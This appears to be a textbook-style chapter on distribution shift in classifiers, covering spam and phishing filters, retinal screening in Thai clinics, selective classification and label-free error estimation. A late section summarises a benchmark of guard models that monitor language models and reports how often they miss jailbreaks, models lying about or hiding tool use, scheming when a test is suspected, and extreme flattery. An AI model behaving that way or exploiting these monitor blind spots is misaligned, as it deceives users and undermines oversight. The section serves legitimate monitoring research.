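The ratios reflect the mailboxes that supplied the training data. At a university, "seminar" is good evidence that a message is legitimate, but at a plumbing firm the word rarely appears. The same filter might block a lottery company's ordinary business mail because it contains the word "prize". Such words can act as shortcuts, like the metal tokens on the pneumonia X-rays.

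Filters in use often combine word counts with other evidence. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, adds up fixed weights for hand-written rules and a weight from its Bayes component. The 2004 version that Cormack and Lynam tested in *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation* flagged a message if the total exceeded 5.

### Senders who respond to the filter

Spammers change their messages in response to better filters, as tumours do not, because they profit only from messages that arrive. Researchers call this adversarial drift. It often changes only the spam, not the legitimate mail, and it can cause a concept shift, as when fraudsters copy genuine delivery notices. Retraining helps, but each improvement to the filter gives spammers a new reason to change their messages.

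Legitimate mail changes too. *A review of spam email detection* (Jáñez-Martino, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) cites research that traces changes in email to new business activities, marketing interests and language. It also cites evidence that features of spam can disappear and later return, so a filter that loses what it learned from old mail may miss old types of spam when they come back.

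The amount of spam can also change suddenly. In *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009) show that daily spam in one mailbox dropped abruptly after McColo, a hosting company that spammers used, was shut down in November 2008. If the remaining spam looked the same as before, this was a label shift, and it would have lowered the filter's PPV.

A filter can also fail when the mail has not changed. The Gmail fault of January 2026, for example, was a service failure, so it is not evidence of distribution shift.

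### Lost messages and delivered frauds

A filter can harm people by blocking a legitimate message they need or by delivering a fraudulent one they believe. Cormack and Lynam point out that the harm from blocking a message depends on its value and on whether the recipient finds it in the spam folder. If a filter blocks 10 in every 10,000 legitimate messages and recipients find 8 of them, the other 2 are lost.

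There is little evidence of actual harm, because researchers usually count errors and do not follow what happens to the recipients. Cormack and Lynam chose error rates as their main measures because the harm from errors is hard to quantify. They do report that the person whose mail they studied overlooked two important messages that had arrived among bursts of spam, and then began using a filter in 2002. Spam that gets past a filter can therefore also cause the recipient to miss legitimate mail. Their results suggest that the legitimate messages filters are likely to block may be the less critical ones, but this comes from one person's mail.

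Jáñez-Martino and colleagues note that users keep reporting scams and attacks that began with spam, even though published accuracies for spam filters are often above 90%. These user reports show that fraud reaches people, but they don't show whether a distribution shift caused the filter to miss it.

### Twenty filters on five collections of mail

Jáñez-Martino and colleagues tested whether filters that do well on one collection of mail also work on others. They used five public collections that researchers often use to develop filters.

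| Collection | Date | Legitimate | Spam | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Spam | 2000 | 2,412 | 481 | A mailing list for linguists |
| SpamAssassin | 2002–2006 | 4,150 | 1,897 | Public forums and donations from users |
| Enron-Spam | 2006 | 16,921 | 12,773 | Six Enron employees, with spam from elsewhere |
| TREC07 | 2007 | 25,220 | 50,199 | One mail server, including decoy accounts |
| CSDMC | 2010 | 2,949 | 1,378 | Public forums |

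They trained four filters on each collection, one for each combination of encoding (bag of words or TF-IDF) and algorithm (naive Bayes or SVM). They limited the vocabulary to 9,000 words. They first tested each filter by ten-fold cross-validation, which splits a collection into ten parts and tests a filter on each part after training it on the other nine. They then tested each filter on the other four collections. The table gives some results for the TF-IDF filters. "Blocked" is the share of legitimate mail that the filter wrongly flagged.

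| Trained on | Tested on | Naive Bayes: accuracy | Naive Bayes: blocked | SVM: accuracy | SVM: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC07 | TREC07 | 96.65% | 1.41% | 99.38% | 0.83% |
| TREC07 | Ling-Spam | 94.05% | 5.97% | 37.37% | 74.38% |
| TREC07 | Enron-Spam | 83.50% | 23.72% | 56.90% | 73.27% |
| CSDMC | CSDMC | 95.51% | 2.96% | 99.04% | 0.58% |
| CSDMC | SpamAssassin | 93.86% | 4.30% | 98.64% | 0.85% |
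| CSDMC | TREC07 | 77.37% | 20.23% | 83.24% | 14.55% |
| CSDMC | Ling-Spam | 51.19% | 56.38% | 54.72% | 52.86% |
| SpamAssassin | CSDMC | 88.84% | 0.48% | 92.24% | 0.88% |

All 20 filters were more than 95% accurate in cross-validation. On other collections, the results ranged from almost no loss of accuracy to complete failure. The SVM trained on TREC07 classified 37% of Ling-Spam messages correctly, whereas a filter that let every message through would have been right on the 83% that are legitimate.

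The highest error rate in the paper's tables is 66.92%, for a bag-of-words naive Bayes filter trained on CSDMC and tested on Ling-Spam. The abstract gives 48.81% as the highest, but that figure covers only naive Bayes with TF-IDF.

The choice of algorithm mattered as much as the choice of collection. When trained on TREC07 and tested on Ling-Spam, naive Bayes kept an accuracy of 94% while the SVM's accuracy fell sharply, even though the SVM had looked better in cross-validation. Jáñez-Martino and colleagues suggest that SVMs have trouble with so many word features. Their settings may also have contributed, since they made the SVM favor fitting the training messages closely over keeping a wide margin between spam and legitimate mail.

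### Why a test on spam alone misleads

The researchers also tested the filters on more recent spam, from an archive that Bruce Guenter has collected from his own mailbox since 1998. The archive contains no legitimate mail, so accuracy on it is the same as sensitivity, the share of spam that a filter catches.

The TF-IDF SVM trained on TREC07 scored 97.23% on English-language spam from 2018, the highest of the 20 filters. Naive Bayes with the same encoding and training data scored 88.88%. A developer who had only this test would choose the SVM without knowing that it blocked 74% of the legitimate mail in Ling-Spam.

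The SVM caught about 97% of the 2018 spam, but a filter that flagged 97% of messages at random would have done equally well. The SVM also flagged about 78% of all messages in Ling-Spam and 83% of those in Enron-Spam, so its high score on the 2018 spam may be due more to flagging unfamiliar mail in general than to recognising new spam.

Filters trained on Enron-Spam had the most consistent results on the Guenter archive. Jáñez-Martino and colleagues think this may be because Enron-Spam includes some older spam from that archive. That is plausible, but the TF-IDF SVM trained on Enron-Spam also blocked 41% to 50% of the legitimate mail in the other four collections, so over-flagging could explain part of its success on the Guenter archive.

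### Source and age

The five collections differ in source and date. Jáñez-Martino and colleagues attribute the losses to both dataset shift and spammers' tactics, and their results can be used to roughly separate the causes.

A similar source seems to have mattered more to performance than a similar date. The SVM trained on CSDMC did much worse on TREC07, the collection closest to CSDMC in date, than on the older SpamAssassin mail, which draws on public forums as CSDMC does. The researchers removed SpamAssassin mail from Enron-Spam to prevent an overlap, but they used CSDMC without changes, so CSDMC and SpamAssassin may share some messages.

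The worst failures involved legitimate mail, so spammers' tactics cannot explain them either. The published rates imply that the SVM trained on TREC07 caught about 96% of the spam in Ling-Spam, so nearly all its errors were legitimate messages it had blocked. Linguists wrote these messages, which probably contained many words that were rare or missing in TREC07. Two-thirds of TREC07 is spam, which may also have made the filter more likely to flag a message with few words from its training data.

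One comparison does suggest that filters become less accurate as mail ages. An SVM trained on SpamAssassin and tested on the newer CSDMC mail blocked only 0.88% of the legitimate messages but missed about 22% of the spam. When trained on CSDMC and tested on SpamAssassin, the SVM missed only about 2.5% of the spam. These results would be expected if spam had changed and legitimate mail had not. Language may also explain the difference, because about 18% of CSDMC is not in English, compared with 5% of SpamAssassin.

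The dates in the table can also mislead. Enron-Spam dates from 2006, but most of the Enron employees' mail in it is from around 2001, when the company went bankrupt. To measure the effect of age properly, researchers need mail that reached the same mailbox over a long period.

### Testing filters in the order the mail arrived

Cross-validation ignores the order in which messages arrived. A filter can train on Thursday's copy of a mass mailing and then be tested on Monday's copy, whereas a filter in use can train only on messages that have already arrived.

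Cormack and Lynam avoided this with chronological testing. They ran eleven versions of six open-source filters on all 49,086 messages that one person received between August 2003 and March 2004. Each filter started with an empty memory, except where it relied on fixed rules. It classified and scored each message in turn, and the test software then supplied the correct label, which the filter could learn from before the next message. To make the labels reliable, the recipient rechecked every message on which a filter disagreed with the current label, and the researchers repeated this until no labels needed correcting. They concluded that content-based filters could remove 98% of spam while losing 0.1% of legitimate mail.

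The TREC spam track, a series of filter evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used the same kind of test. Researchers who run cross-validation on TREC07, which comes from this track, discard the order of arrival that the collection was meant to preserve.

A chronological test can still overestimate a filter's accuracy. Cormack and Lynam assumed that the recipient reports every error immediately and correctly. In practice, people seldom search the spam folder, so they report spam that reached the inbox more often than legitimate messages that the filter blocked. The result also does not show how long a filter would remain accurate without constant correction.

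### What happens when the training mail is old

Martins da Cruz and Cormack studied spam filters that nobody updates. They used two private collections of mail, each from a single recipient, one in an English-speaking country and the other in a French-speaking country. The English collection covers about eight months and contains 8,017 legitimate and 151,983 spam messages. They always tested the filter on the most recent month and trained it on one earlier month at a time, starting with the month just before the test and moving further back.

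Error here is 1 − AUROC. On the English collection it was 0.02% with training mail from the previous month, 0.2% with mail from about six months before the test and 0.1% with mail from about seven months before. The error rose as much as tenfold, but the filter still ranked mail very well, with an AUROC of 0.998 at worst. For one person's mail over half a year, using older training mail did far less damage than the change of source did to many of the filters in the cross-corpus experiment. The two experiments used different filters and measures, so the comparison is only rough.

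The researchers also replaced only one class of the training data with older mail. Providers may be tempted to combine new spam with old legitimate mail, because spam is easy to collect with decoy addresses while recent legitimate mail is hard to get. This combination made the filter worse than training on old mail of both kinds, even though half the training data were more recent. Combining new legitimate mail with old spam had the same effect.

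The filter had learned to tell old messages from new ones. Emails contain many clues to their date, such as the date line, the time zone offset during summer time, the version of the server software and phrases like "thanks for making 2006 a great year". If all the legitimate training mail is from last year and all the spam is from this year, these clues predict the label perfectly. But this year's legitimate mail also contains the features that the filter has learned to associate with spam. Errors rose sharply once the old training mail came from the previous calendar year.

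DeGrave's COVID-19 networks learned the same shortcut from positive and negative X-rays that came from different sources. To find the clues, Martins da Cruz and Cormack trained the filter to distinguish new messages from old ones and looked at which features it used. They report that mixing spam and legitimate mail of different ages can improve a filter if the developer first removes these clues.

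### Recent tests on phishing and fraud

Three papers from 2026 test filters on newer attacks. *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* (Fernando and Komninos) covers web addresses used in phishing, *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues) covers text messages, and *AURA* (Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun) covers email. Only the first paper includes harmless examples from recent years.

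| Study | Malicious test data | Harmless test data |
|---|---|---|
| Fernando and Komninos | Phishing addresses, 2019–2024 | Harmless addresses from the same datasets |
| Salman and colleagues | 913 fraudulent texts, 2024 | None |
| Berjawi and colleagues | Phishing and spam emails, 2015–2025 | Old emails from Enron |

Fernando and Komninos took about 10,000 web addresses from each of four datasets, dated 2016, 2019, 2021 and 2024. They trained three kinds of classifier on features of each address, such as its domain, its characters and whether it redirects the visitor. The table shows results for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

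| Trained on | Tested on | Phishing caught | Harmless addresses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | 86.3% | 10.8% |
| 2016 | 2019 | 56.2% | 21.4% |
| 2016 | 2021 | 65.9% | 33.4% |
| 2016 | 2024 | 56.9% | 19.3% |
| 2019 | 2024 | 68.1% | 19.7% |
| 2021 | 2024 | 68.9% | 19.7% |

Both kinds of error rose on later data, so a badly placed threshold cannot fully explain the losses. But the losses did not grow steadily as the gap between training and test years widened. The classifier trained on 2016 data did no worse on 2024 addresses than on 2019 addresses, and training on 2021 data was hardly better than training on 2019 data. Each year's data came from a different repository, so the table may reflect differences between repositories as much as changes in phishing.

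The researchers also tried a correction that measures how far each address is from known phishing and known harmless addresses, and reverses the classification if the address is closer to the other class. For the classifier trained on 2016 data, this raised detection on 2024 addresses from 56.9% to 74.1% and lowered false positives from 19.3% to 10.3%. The correction used a calibration sample from a different distribution, so some of the gain may come from the extra data. The tables give identical results for two algorithms on the 2021 data, and for one algorithm trained on two different years, which suggests copying errors.

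The text-message study has a more encouraging result. Salman and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, on messages from 2012 to 2024, then tested it on 913 fraudulent texts that the public had reported to the website Smishtank. It caught 910 of them, or 99.67%.

This does not show that the detector will keep working as it ages, because its training data also run to 2024. The researchers found that 93.3% of the Smishtank messages were at least moderately similar in meaning to some spam message in the training data. The test has no legitimate messages, so it gives no false-positive rate. The detector flagged only 0.30% of legitimate messages in the researchers' own test data, but that low rate may not hold for messages from other sources, since the TREC07 SVM also had a low false-positive rate on its own collection.

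Seven detectors published by other developers give a better indication of how detectors transfer. Salman and colleagues tested them on 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages. These were the most accurate of the eleven they could run, but each still missed between 9% and 32% of the spam. Six flagged less than 1% of the legitimate messages, and the seventh flagged 13%. Outsiders don't know exactly what data the developers used for training, but the results suggest that broad, recent training data helps more than the type of model, since several detectors that did poorly were also versions of BERT.

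### AURA and the old Enron mail

AURA is a two-stage email filter. A random forest first examines the links in a message and classifies the message by itself if it is confident. If it is not, a small language model, rather than a human reviewer, reads the text, and the filter averages the two scores. Messages without links go straight to the language model.

Berjawi and colleagues trained the language model on eight collections of email. Six contain real mail, none of it from a collection later than 2010, and two contain synthetic messages. They report results as an F1 score, which combines PPV and sensitivity:

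F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity ÷ (PPV + sensitivity)

F1 is 1 for a perfect filter and is low if either PPV or sensitivity is low. AURA's F1 was 0.986 on held-back mail from the training collections. It was 0.950 on the first outside test, which combined 3,000 phishing emails from 2015 to 2025 with 3,000 Enron messages. It was 0.944 on the second, which combined 39,439 messages from the Guenter archive, covering the same years, with an equal number from Enron.

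A small drop in a high F1 score can mean a large increase in errors, though Berjawi and colleagues call this decline modest. If the reported PPV and sensitivity refer to malicious mail, as the paper defines them, AURA wrongly flagged about 1.6% of legitimate messages in the first test and about 5.5% in the phishing test. The share of malicious mail it missed rose from 1.5% to 4.5%. In a mailbox where 1,000 of 10,000 messages are malicious, the number of legitimate messages wrongly flagged would rise from about 144 to 492, and these would make up about a third of all flagged mail.

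Adding the link stage to AURA's language model made the filter more accurate on all three tests but did not reduce the loss from the shift. The language model alone started from an F1 of 0.950 and lost 0.032 and 0.041 on the two outside tests, while the full system started higher and lost 0.036 and 0.042. These results do not support the paper's claim that AURA's robustness comes partly from its two-stage design.

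AURA's sensitivity on the phishing emails also declined over time, from 99% in 2017 to 91% in 2025. Berjawi and colleagues suggest that fraudsters' use of language models may be one reason, although the test does not identify which messages a language model wrote. AURA's worst year on the Guenter archive was 2019, before such tools were common. A 2024 study by Afane and colleagues provides more direct evidence. When a language model reworded phishing emails, the F1 score of Gmail's filter fell from 0.968 to 0.888, and SpamAssassin's fell by a similar amount.

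The more serious limitation of the AURA tests is that the legitimate mail, from Enron, is more than twenty years old, while the malicious messages are at most ten years old. A filter could therefore do well partly by recognising modern mail, as in the experiments with old and new training samples. Enron's employees did not receive password resets from online services or requests to sign a document in the cloud, which current phishing imitates. AURA's false-positive rate on such mail could be much higher than 5.5%, and neither outside test can measure it. The researchers describe both tests as entirely separate from the training data, but they report checking for duplicates only within the training collections.

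Researchers probably still use Enron's mail because few people will make their private mail public, and Enron's was released through an investigation of the company. Martins da Cruz and Cormack had recent spam and legitimate mail from the same mailboxes, but they had to keep it private, so other researchers cannot check their results or try a newer filter on the same messages. A mail provider can test a filter on its own recent spam and legitimate mail, provided that it can find the legitimate messages its current filter is blocking.

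## Classifiers that refuse unfamiliar inputs

Most of the classifiers described so far return an answer for every input, no matter how different it is from their training data. In selective classification, a classifier can instead refuse an input and pass it to a person. This prevents an error only if someone then examines the case properly. In medicine, the patient may have to make another trip and take another day off work for that examination.

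### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy damages the blood vessels of the retina and can blind people with diabetes if doctors find it too late. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only 200 retinal specialists, half of them in Bangkok, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019). Most patients live at least 100 km from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors usually practise, so nurses in local clinics photograph patients' retinas and send the images to a specialist elsewhere.

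Google developed a neural network that looks for signs of the disease in these photographs. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used it in 11 Thai clinics. Before the system was introduced, nurses typically emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks, and Beede and colleagues report that results usually came back within one to two weeks. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports waits of up to ten weeks. The network could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

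Google had trained the network on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any image below a set quality. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. That is the share of images, so the share of patients affected may have been different.

Under the original protocol, a rejected image led to an automatic referral to an eye specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard on patients who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses sometimes wasted time retaking or editing rejected images, and were frustrated when they believed the eye was healthy and the referral unnecessary. Slow internet connections caused further delays. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and one nurse said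 her clinic could screen only 10 patients in the first two hours.

Rejecting a fifth of the images is not unusual for human readers. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* (2019), different readers called between 3% and 27% of images ungradable. The paper also cites evidence that about half of patients with ungradable images have significant eye disease, so some rejections probably led to useful appointments. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that a blur or a dark area can hide the features needed for a diagnosis. After seeing the problems in the clinics, the researchers changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed each rejected image alongside the patient's medical records before deciding whether the patient needed to travel.

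*AI in the "Real World"* (2020) describes the Thai case as a failure of the system in use. The system fit poorly into the clinics' work, but it detected disease accurately. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of the system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. For vision-threatening disease, its sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retinal specialists who also read every image. Its specificity was 95.4%, and theirs was 95.5%.

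The accuracy study appeared two years after the fieldwork, but it ran from December 2018 to March 2020, so its results do not reflect later improvements to the system. In the study, 31.5% of patients were referred to a specialist. This total combines referrals for retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so it does not show how many patients had to travel only because the system refused their images. Yuan and Lee (2022) argue in a comment on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, that some expected benefits remain unproven, including better attendance after an immediate referral and more objective decisions about which images are ungradable.

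More recent evidence comes from other countries. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) checks the accuracy of Google's system after it had screened more than 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading* (2025) compared several vendors' products in a real screening service. The products had high sensitivity for medium-risk and high-risk disease, but their false-positive rates among people with no observable retinopathy ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%. A clinic therefore cannot assume that another product will match the specificity of Google's system in Thailand.

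### How a classifier decides to refuse

Google's system refused images because of their quality. A more general approach gives every input x a confidence score g(x) and refuses the input if the score is below a threshold τ:

output = the predicted class if g(x) ≥ τ, and a refusal otherwise

The simplest confidence score is the maximum class probability. A neural network first computes a raw score zₖ for each class k, then converts the raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

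pₖ = exp(zₖ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The classifier refuses if the largest of these probabilities is too low. For example, with a threshold of 0.8 it would answer when the probabilities are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 but refuse when they are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. This requires no extra computation, because the network computes the probabilities anyway.

This score can miss unfamiliar inputs because softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores. Raw scores of 9 and 1 give the first class a probability of 99.97%, and so do raw scores of 4 and −4. An unfamiliar image may produce weak evidence for every class and still get a high maximum probability if one class scores well above the rest. Some researchers therefore use the largest raw score instead.

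Another method is to train several networks on the same task and measure how much they disagree. Suppose five networks give one scan disease probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, and all five give another scan 0.57. The average is 0.57 for both scans, but the disagreement over the first suggests that the training data did not determine how to read it. However, networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer. Monte Carlo dropout, a version that takes less computation, runs one network many times with random parts switched off and compares the results.

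The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the training data. Developers calculate the mean μ of the network's embeddings of the training data and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number in an embedding varies and how the numbers vary together. The distance of a new input with embedding z is then:

D(x) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

For a single number, the Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. For several numbers, it also accounts for which combinations of values are common. Suppose a network records the brightness of the left and right halves of a retinal photograph, each with a standard deviation of 1. The two have a correlation of 0.9 because a well-lit photograph is usually bright on both sides. A photograph 2 units above average on both sides has a Mahalanobis distance of about 2.1. One that is 2 units above average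 on the left and 2 below on the right has the same straight-line distance from the mean, but its Mahalanobis distance is about 8.9 because bright left halves hardly ever occur with dark right halves.

A large distance means low confidence, so the classifier refuses when D(x) is above a limit. The method works only if the embedding reflects what makes an input unusual. For example, a network that has learned to ignore colour may place a photograph with wrong colours among the normal ones.

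All these scores apply to one input at a time, unlike tests for a shift in a whole batch of data. Developers usually choose the threshold using familiar data, so they do not know in advance how many inputs the classifier will refuse at a new site.

### The risk–coverage curve

Coverage is the share of inputs that a classifier answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the confidence threshold τ lowers coverage. It also lowers risk if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence scores than correct ones. The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible threshold.

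In a hypothetical example, a classifier reads 1,000 retinal images and gets 50 wrong. The table shows what happens as it refuses more of the images it is least confident about.

| Images refused | Errors among refused images | Coverage | Errors left | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 50 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 24 | 90% | 26 | 2.9% |
| 200 | 35 | 80% | 15 | 1.9% |
| 400 | 43 | 60% | 7 | 1.2% |

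With 200 refusals, the classifier makes 15 errors in 800 answers, a risk of 1.9%. Refusing 200 images at random would have removed about 10 errors and kept the risk at 5%. Later refusals remove fewer errors: the first 100 remove 24, the next 100 remove 11, and the 200 after that remove only 8.

The curve does not show what happens to the people whose images are refused. Refusing 200 images sends 200 people for another examination, although the classifier would have read 165 of their images correctly. If 40 of the 200 never attend, they get no result. With the 15 errors that remain among the accepted images, 55 people are then without a correct result, even if the specialists make no mistakes with the 160 who attend. Without refusals, there would have been 50. In this example, refusing reduces the number of people without a correct result only if fewer than 35 of the 200 miss the examination.

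The harm depends on how many of the absent patients are ill. If 5% of them have an eye disease, 2 people go undiagnosed, but if half do, as in the evidence on ungradable images, the number is 20. The classifier's original 50 errors might have included fewer than 20 missed patients, since some would have been false alarms. This comparison somewhat overstates the harm from refusal, because patients with a positive result also need an appointment, and some of them would not attend either.

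The revised Thai protocol reduces this harm without changing the classifier. Suppose specialists can read 120 of the 200 refused images remotely, so only 80 patients have to travel. If a fifth of those 80 don't go, as before, 16 people get no result, and the number without a correct result falls from 55 to 31.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Classifiers do not always get unfamiliar inputs wrong. A classifier may read an image from a new camera correctly because the disease looks the same. It may also misread an ordinary image because the disease is at an early stage. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would refuse the first image and accept the second.

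Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, criticise research on OOD detection for confusing these two tasks. Many researchers say they aim to catch a classifier's errors, but test only whether a method can tell images in one dataset from images in another. Such a test rewards a method for accepting familiar images even when the classifier misclassifies them.

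The difference matters in the retinal example. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 images come from a new camera, and the classifier misreads 10 of these and 40 of the other 900. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would refuse exactly those 100 images, but this would lower risk only from 5.0% to 4.4%. Using the confidence score in the table to refuse 100 images lowers risk to 2.9%, because the refused images are ones the classifier is likely to misread.

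It is also often unclear what should count as unfamiliar. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learns to distinguish apes from bears. A photograph of a house number is outside its task, and either answer would be wrong. It is harder to decide whether an ape from a breed missing from the training data should count as unfamiliar, since the correct answer is still "ape" and the classifier may well give it. Most earlier OOD detection research had tested detectors only on images from new classes. In a hospital, this would mean testing a classifier on diseases missing from its training data but not on familiar diseases imaged with a different scanner.

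Another problem is that some methods change the classifier itself. If a method makes the classifier less accurate, the added errors may be easy to detect, so the method may appear to detect errors better. Jaeger and colleagues recommend comparing methods by the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which averages the risk over all thresholds. A lower AURC is better. A method achieves a low AURC only if the classifier makes few errors or the score puts most of its errors among the first inputs to be refused.

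They then compared methods from four research fields, including Monte Carlo dropout and the Mahalanobis distance, on a wide range of shifts. The tests included tumour images from a new hospital (Camelyon17-WILDS), wildlife photographs, blurred or otherwise corrupted images, and entirely new classes. The best method overall was the maximum class probability, the simple baseline that the newer methods were meant to improve on.

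This is good evidence that a hospital should try the simple score before adopting a complicated one. It does not show that the simple score is good enough, or best for every kind of shift. In the simulation by Sahoo and colleagues, for example, the toxicity classifier made most of its errors with high confidence after its embeddings drifted, so a confidence threshold would have missed most of them.

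### Safety classifiers on unfamiliar conversations

Companies that run language models often use a guard model, a classifier that flags unsafe conversations between users and the language model. Existing guard models are hard to test on unfamiliar kinds of harm because their developers have usually trained them on very large collections of known failures. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own guard models on deliberately restricted data. Their benchmark is MOOD, short for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

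The guard models' training set contains 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. To make it, the researchers took prompts from an existing dataset, had a language model answer them with different degrees of harmful intent, and had another model judge the harm in each answer. They left out seven kinds of failure and built a test set for each. In four of these sets the prompts are unfamiliar:

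- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a language model's safety training;
- conversations in which the model lies about a software tool that failed or does not exist;
- conversations in which it hides its use of a tool, for example to send private data to outsiders;
- requests for code that the model answers with insecure code.

The other three combine familiar prompts with unfamiliar responses, in which the model flatters the user to an extreme degree, tries to control what the user does, or schemes. Scheming here means that the model's written reasoning mentions a possible test and the model changes its behaviour while planning harm.

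Feng and colleagues set each threshold so that the classifier flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, then measured its sensitivity on unsafe ones. They also tried adding an OOD score to the guard model's own score:

combined score = guard score + λ × OOD score

The weight λ was the largest that did not reduce sensitivity on familiar unsafe conversations, and was chosen without using any unfamiliar data. The OOD scores included the Mahalanobis distance from safe training conversations and perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts each piece of text in a new conversation. The table gives results for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters.

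| Conversations flagged | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of harm | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
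| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Harmless Swahili (false alarms) | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

The guard model caught about nine in ten familiar failures but hardly any of the insecure code or the deception about tools. Feng and colleagues report that adding both OOD scores raised average sensitivity from 38.8% to 45.7% across familiar and unfamiliar kinds of harm. For the seven unfamiliar sets alone, the table shows an average rise from 31.3% to 39.2%, so even with both scores the classifier missed about three in five unfamiliar failures on average.

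Perplexity helped most when much of the response was unusual, as in extreme flattery. A deceptive response about a failed tool may contain only a few unusual words, and averaging perplexity over the whole conversation hides them. Mahalanobis distance brought the largest relative gains where the guard model's embeddings were furthest from their usual pattern, although the gains for insecure code and deception about tools started from a baseline near zero.

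An ensemble of five guard models, using the models' highest score for each conversation, did slightly worse than a single model because their scores were very similar.

Larger guard models did better, but adding an OOD score to a small one helped at least as much as making it much larger. In the Qwen2.5 family, the best combination of a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model and an OOD score matched or beat a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone.

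More varied training data helped with only some failures. The researchers trained a guard model on the original data and six of the seven unfamiliar sets, tested it on the seventh, and repeated this with each set as the test set. To check whether the variety itself helped, they compared the result with the failures caught by at least one of six separate models, each trained on only one of the extra sets. Training on all six together helped a lot with scheming and hidden tool use, but little with most of the others.

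The last row of the table shows the false alarms caused by flagging unfamiliar conversations. The test used 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model alone correctly flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis distance as an OOD score, it wrongly flagged 98.4% because they were unfamiliar.

The false-positive rate of 1% on familiar conversations does not reflect this. Suppose a service has 10,000 harmless conversations, 200 of them in Swahili. The combination with the Mahalanobis distance would flag about 197 of the Swahili conversations and 98 of the others. The Swahili conversations, 2% of the total, would account for two-thirds of the false alarms.

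A different OOD score flagged far fewer of the Swahili conversations, only 1.1%. The researchers asked a language model trained only to follow general instructions how certain it was that a conversation was acceptable, and combined its answer with the guard model's score. This raised average sensitivity on the seven unfamiliar sets from 31.3% to 34.0%.

Developers can also add harmless examples to the data that define what is familiar. Adding 20 Swahili conversations cut the false-alarm rate of the Mahalanobis combination from 98.4% to 7.6% without changing its average sensitivity. But someone first has to notice the false alarms and confirm that the conversations are harmless, and each new language or topic may need its own examples. The benchmark has no harmful conversations in Swahili, so it does not test whether the added examples make harm in that language harder to detect.

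## Estimating error at a new site without labels

A hospital considering a classifier can usually run it on its own patients long before it knows their diagnoses. Suppose the classifier detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. The developer tested it on 1,000 labelled patients, 200 of whom had pneumonia, and found a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. The classifier therefore missed 40 cases and raised 80 false alarms, an error rate of 12%. The hospital has X-rays, ages and the classifier's scores for 10,000 recent patients, but no confirmed diagnoses. To estimate the error rate on these patients, it has to assume that some property of the developer's data also holds for its own.

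### Reweighting the developer's test patients

Under covariate shift, patients with the same X-ray and age have the same probability of pneumonia at both sites, so the hospital can reuse the developer's results by giving more weight to the types of patient it sees more often. This method is called importance weighting:

estimated error = (1 ÷ n) × Σᵢ w(xᵢ) × errorᵢ, with w(x) = q(x) ÷ p(x)

Here n is the number of labelled test patients, and errorᵢ is 1 if the classifier got patient i wrong and 0 otherwise. The weight w(x) is how common patients like x are at the hospital, divided by how common they are in the developer's data. The table gives an example with two age groups.

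| Age | Developer's patients | Errors | Share at developer | Share at hospital | Weight | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 800 | 80 | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 40 |
| 65 and over | 200 | 40 | 20% | 60% | 3 | 120 |

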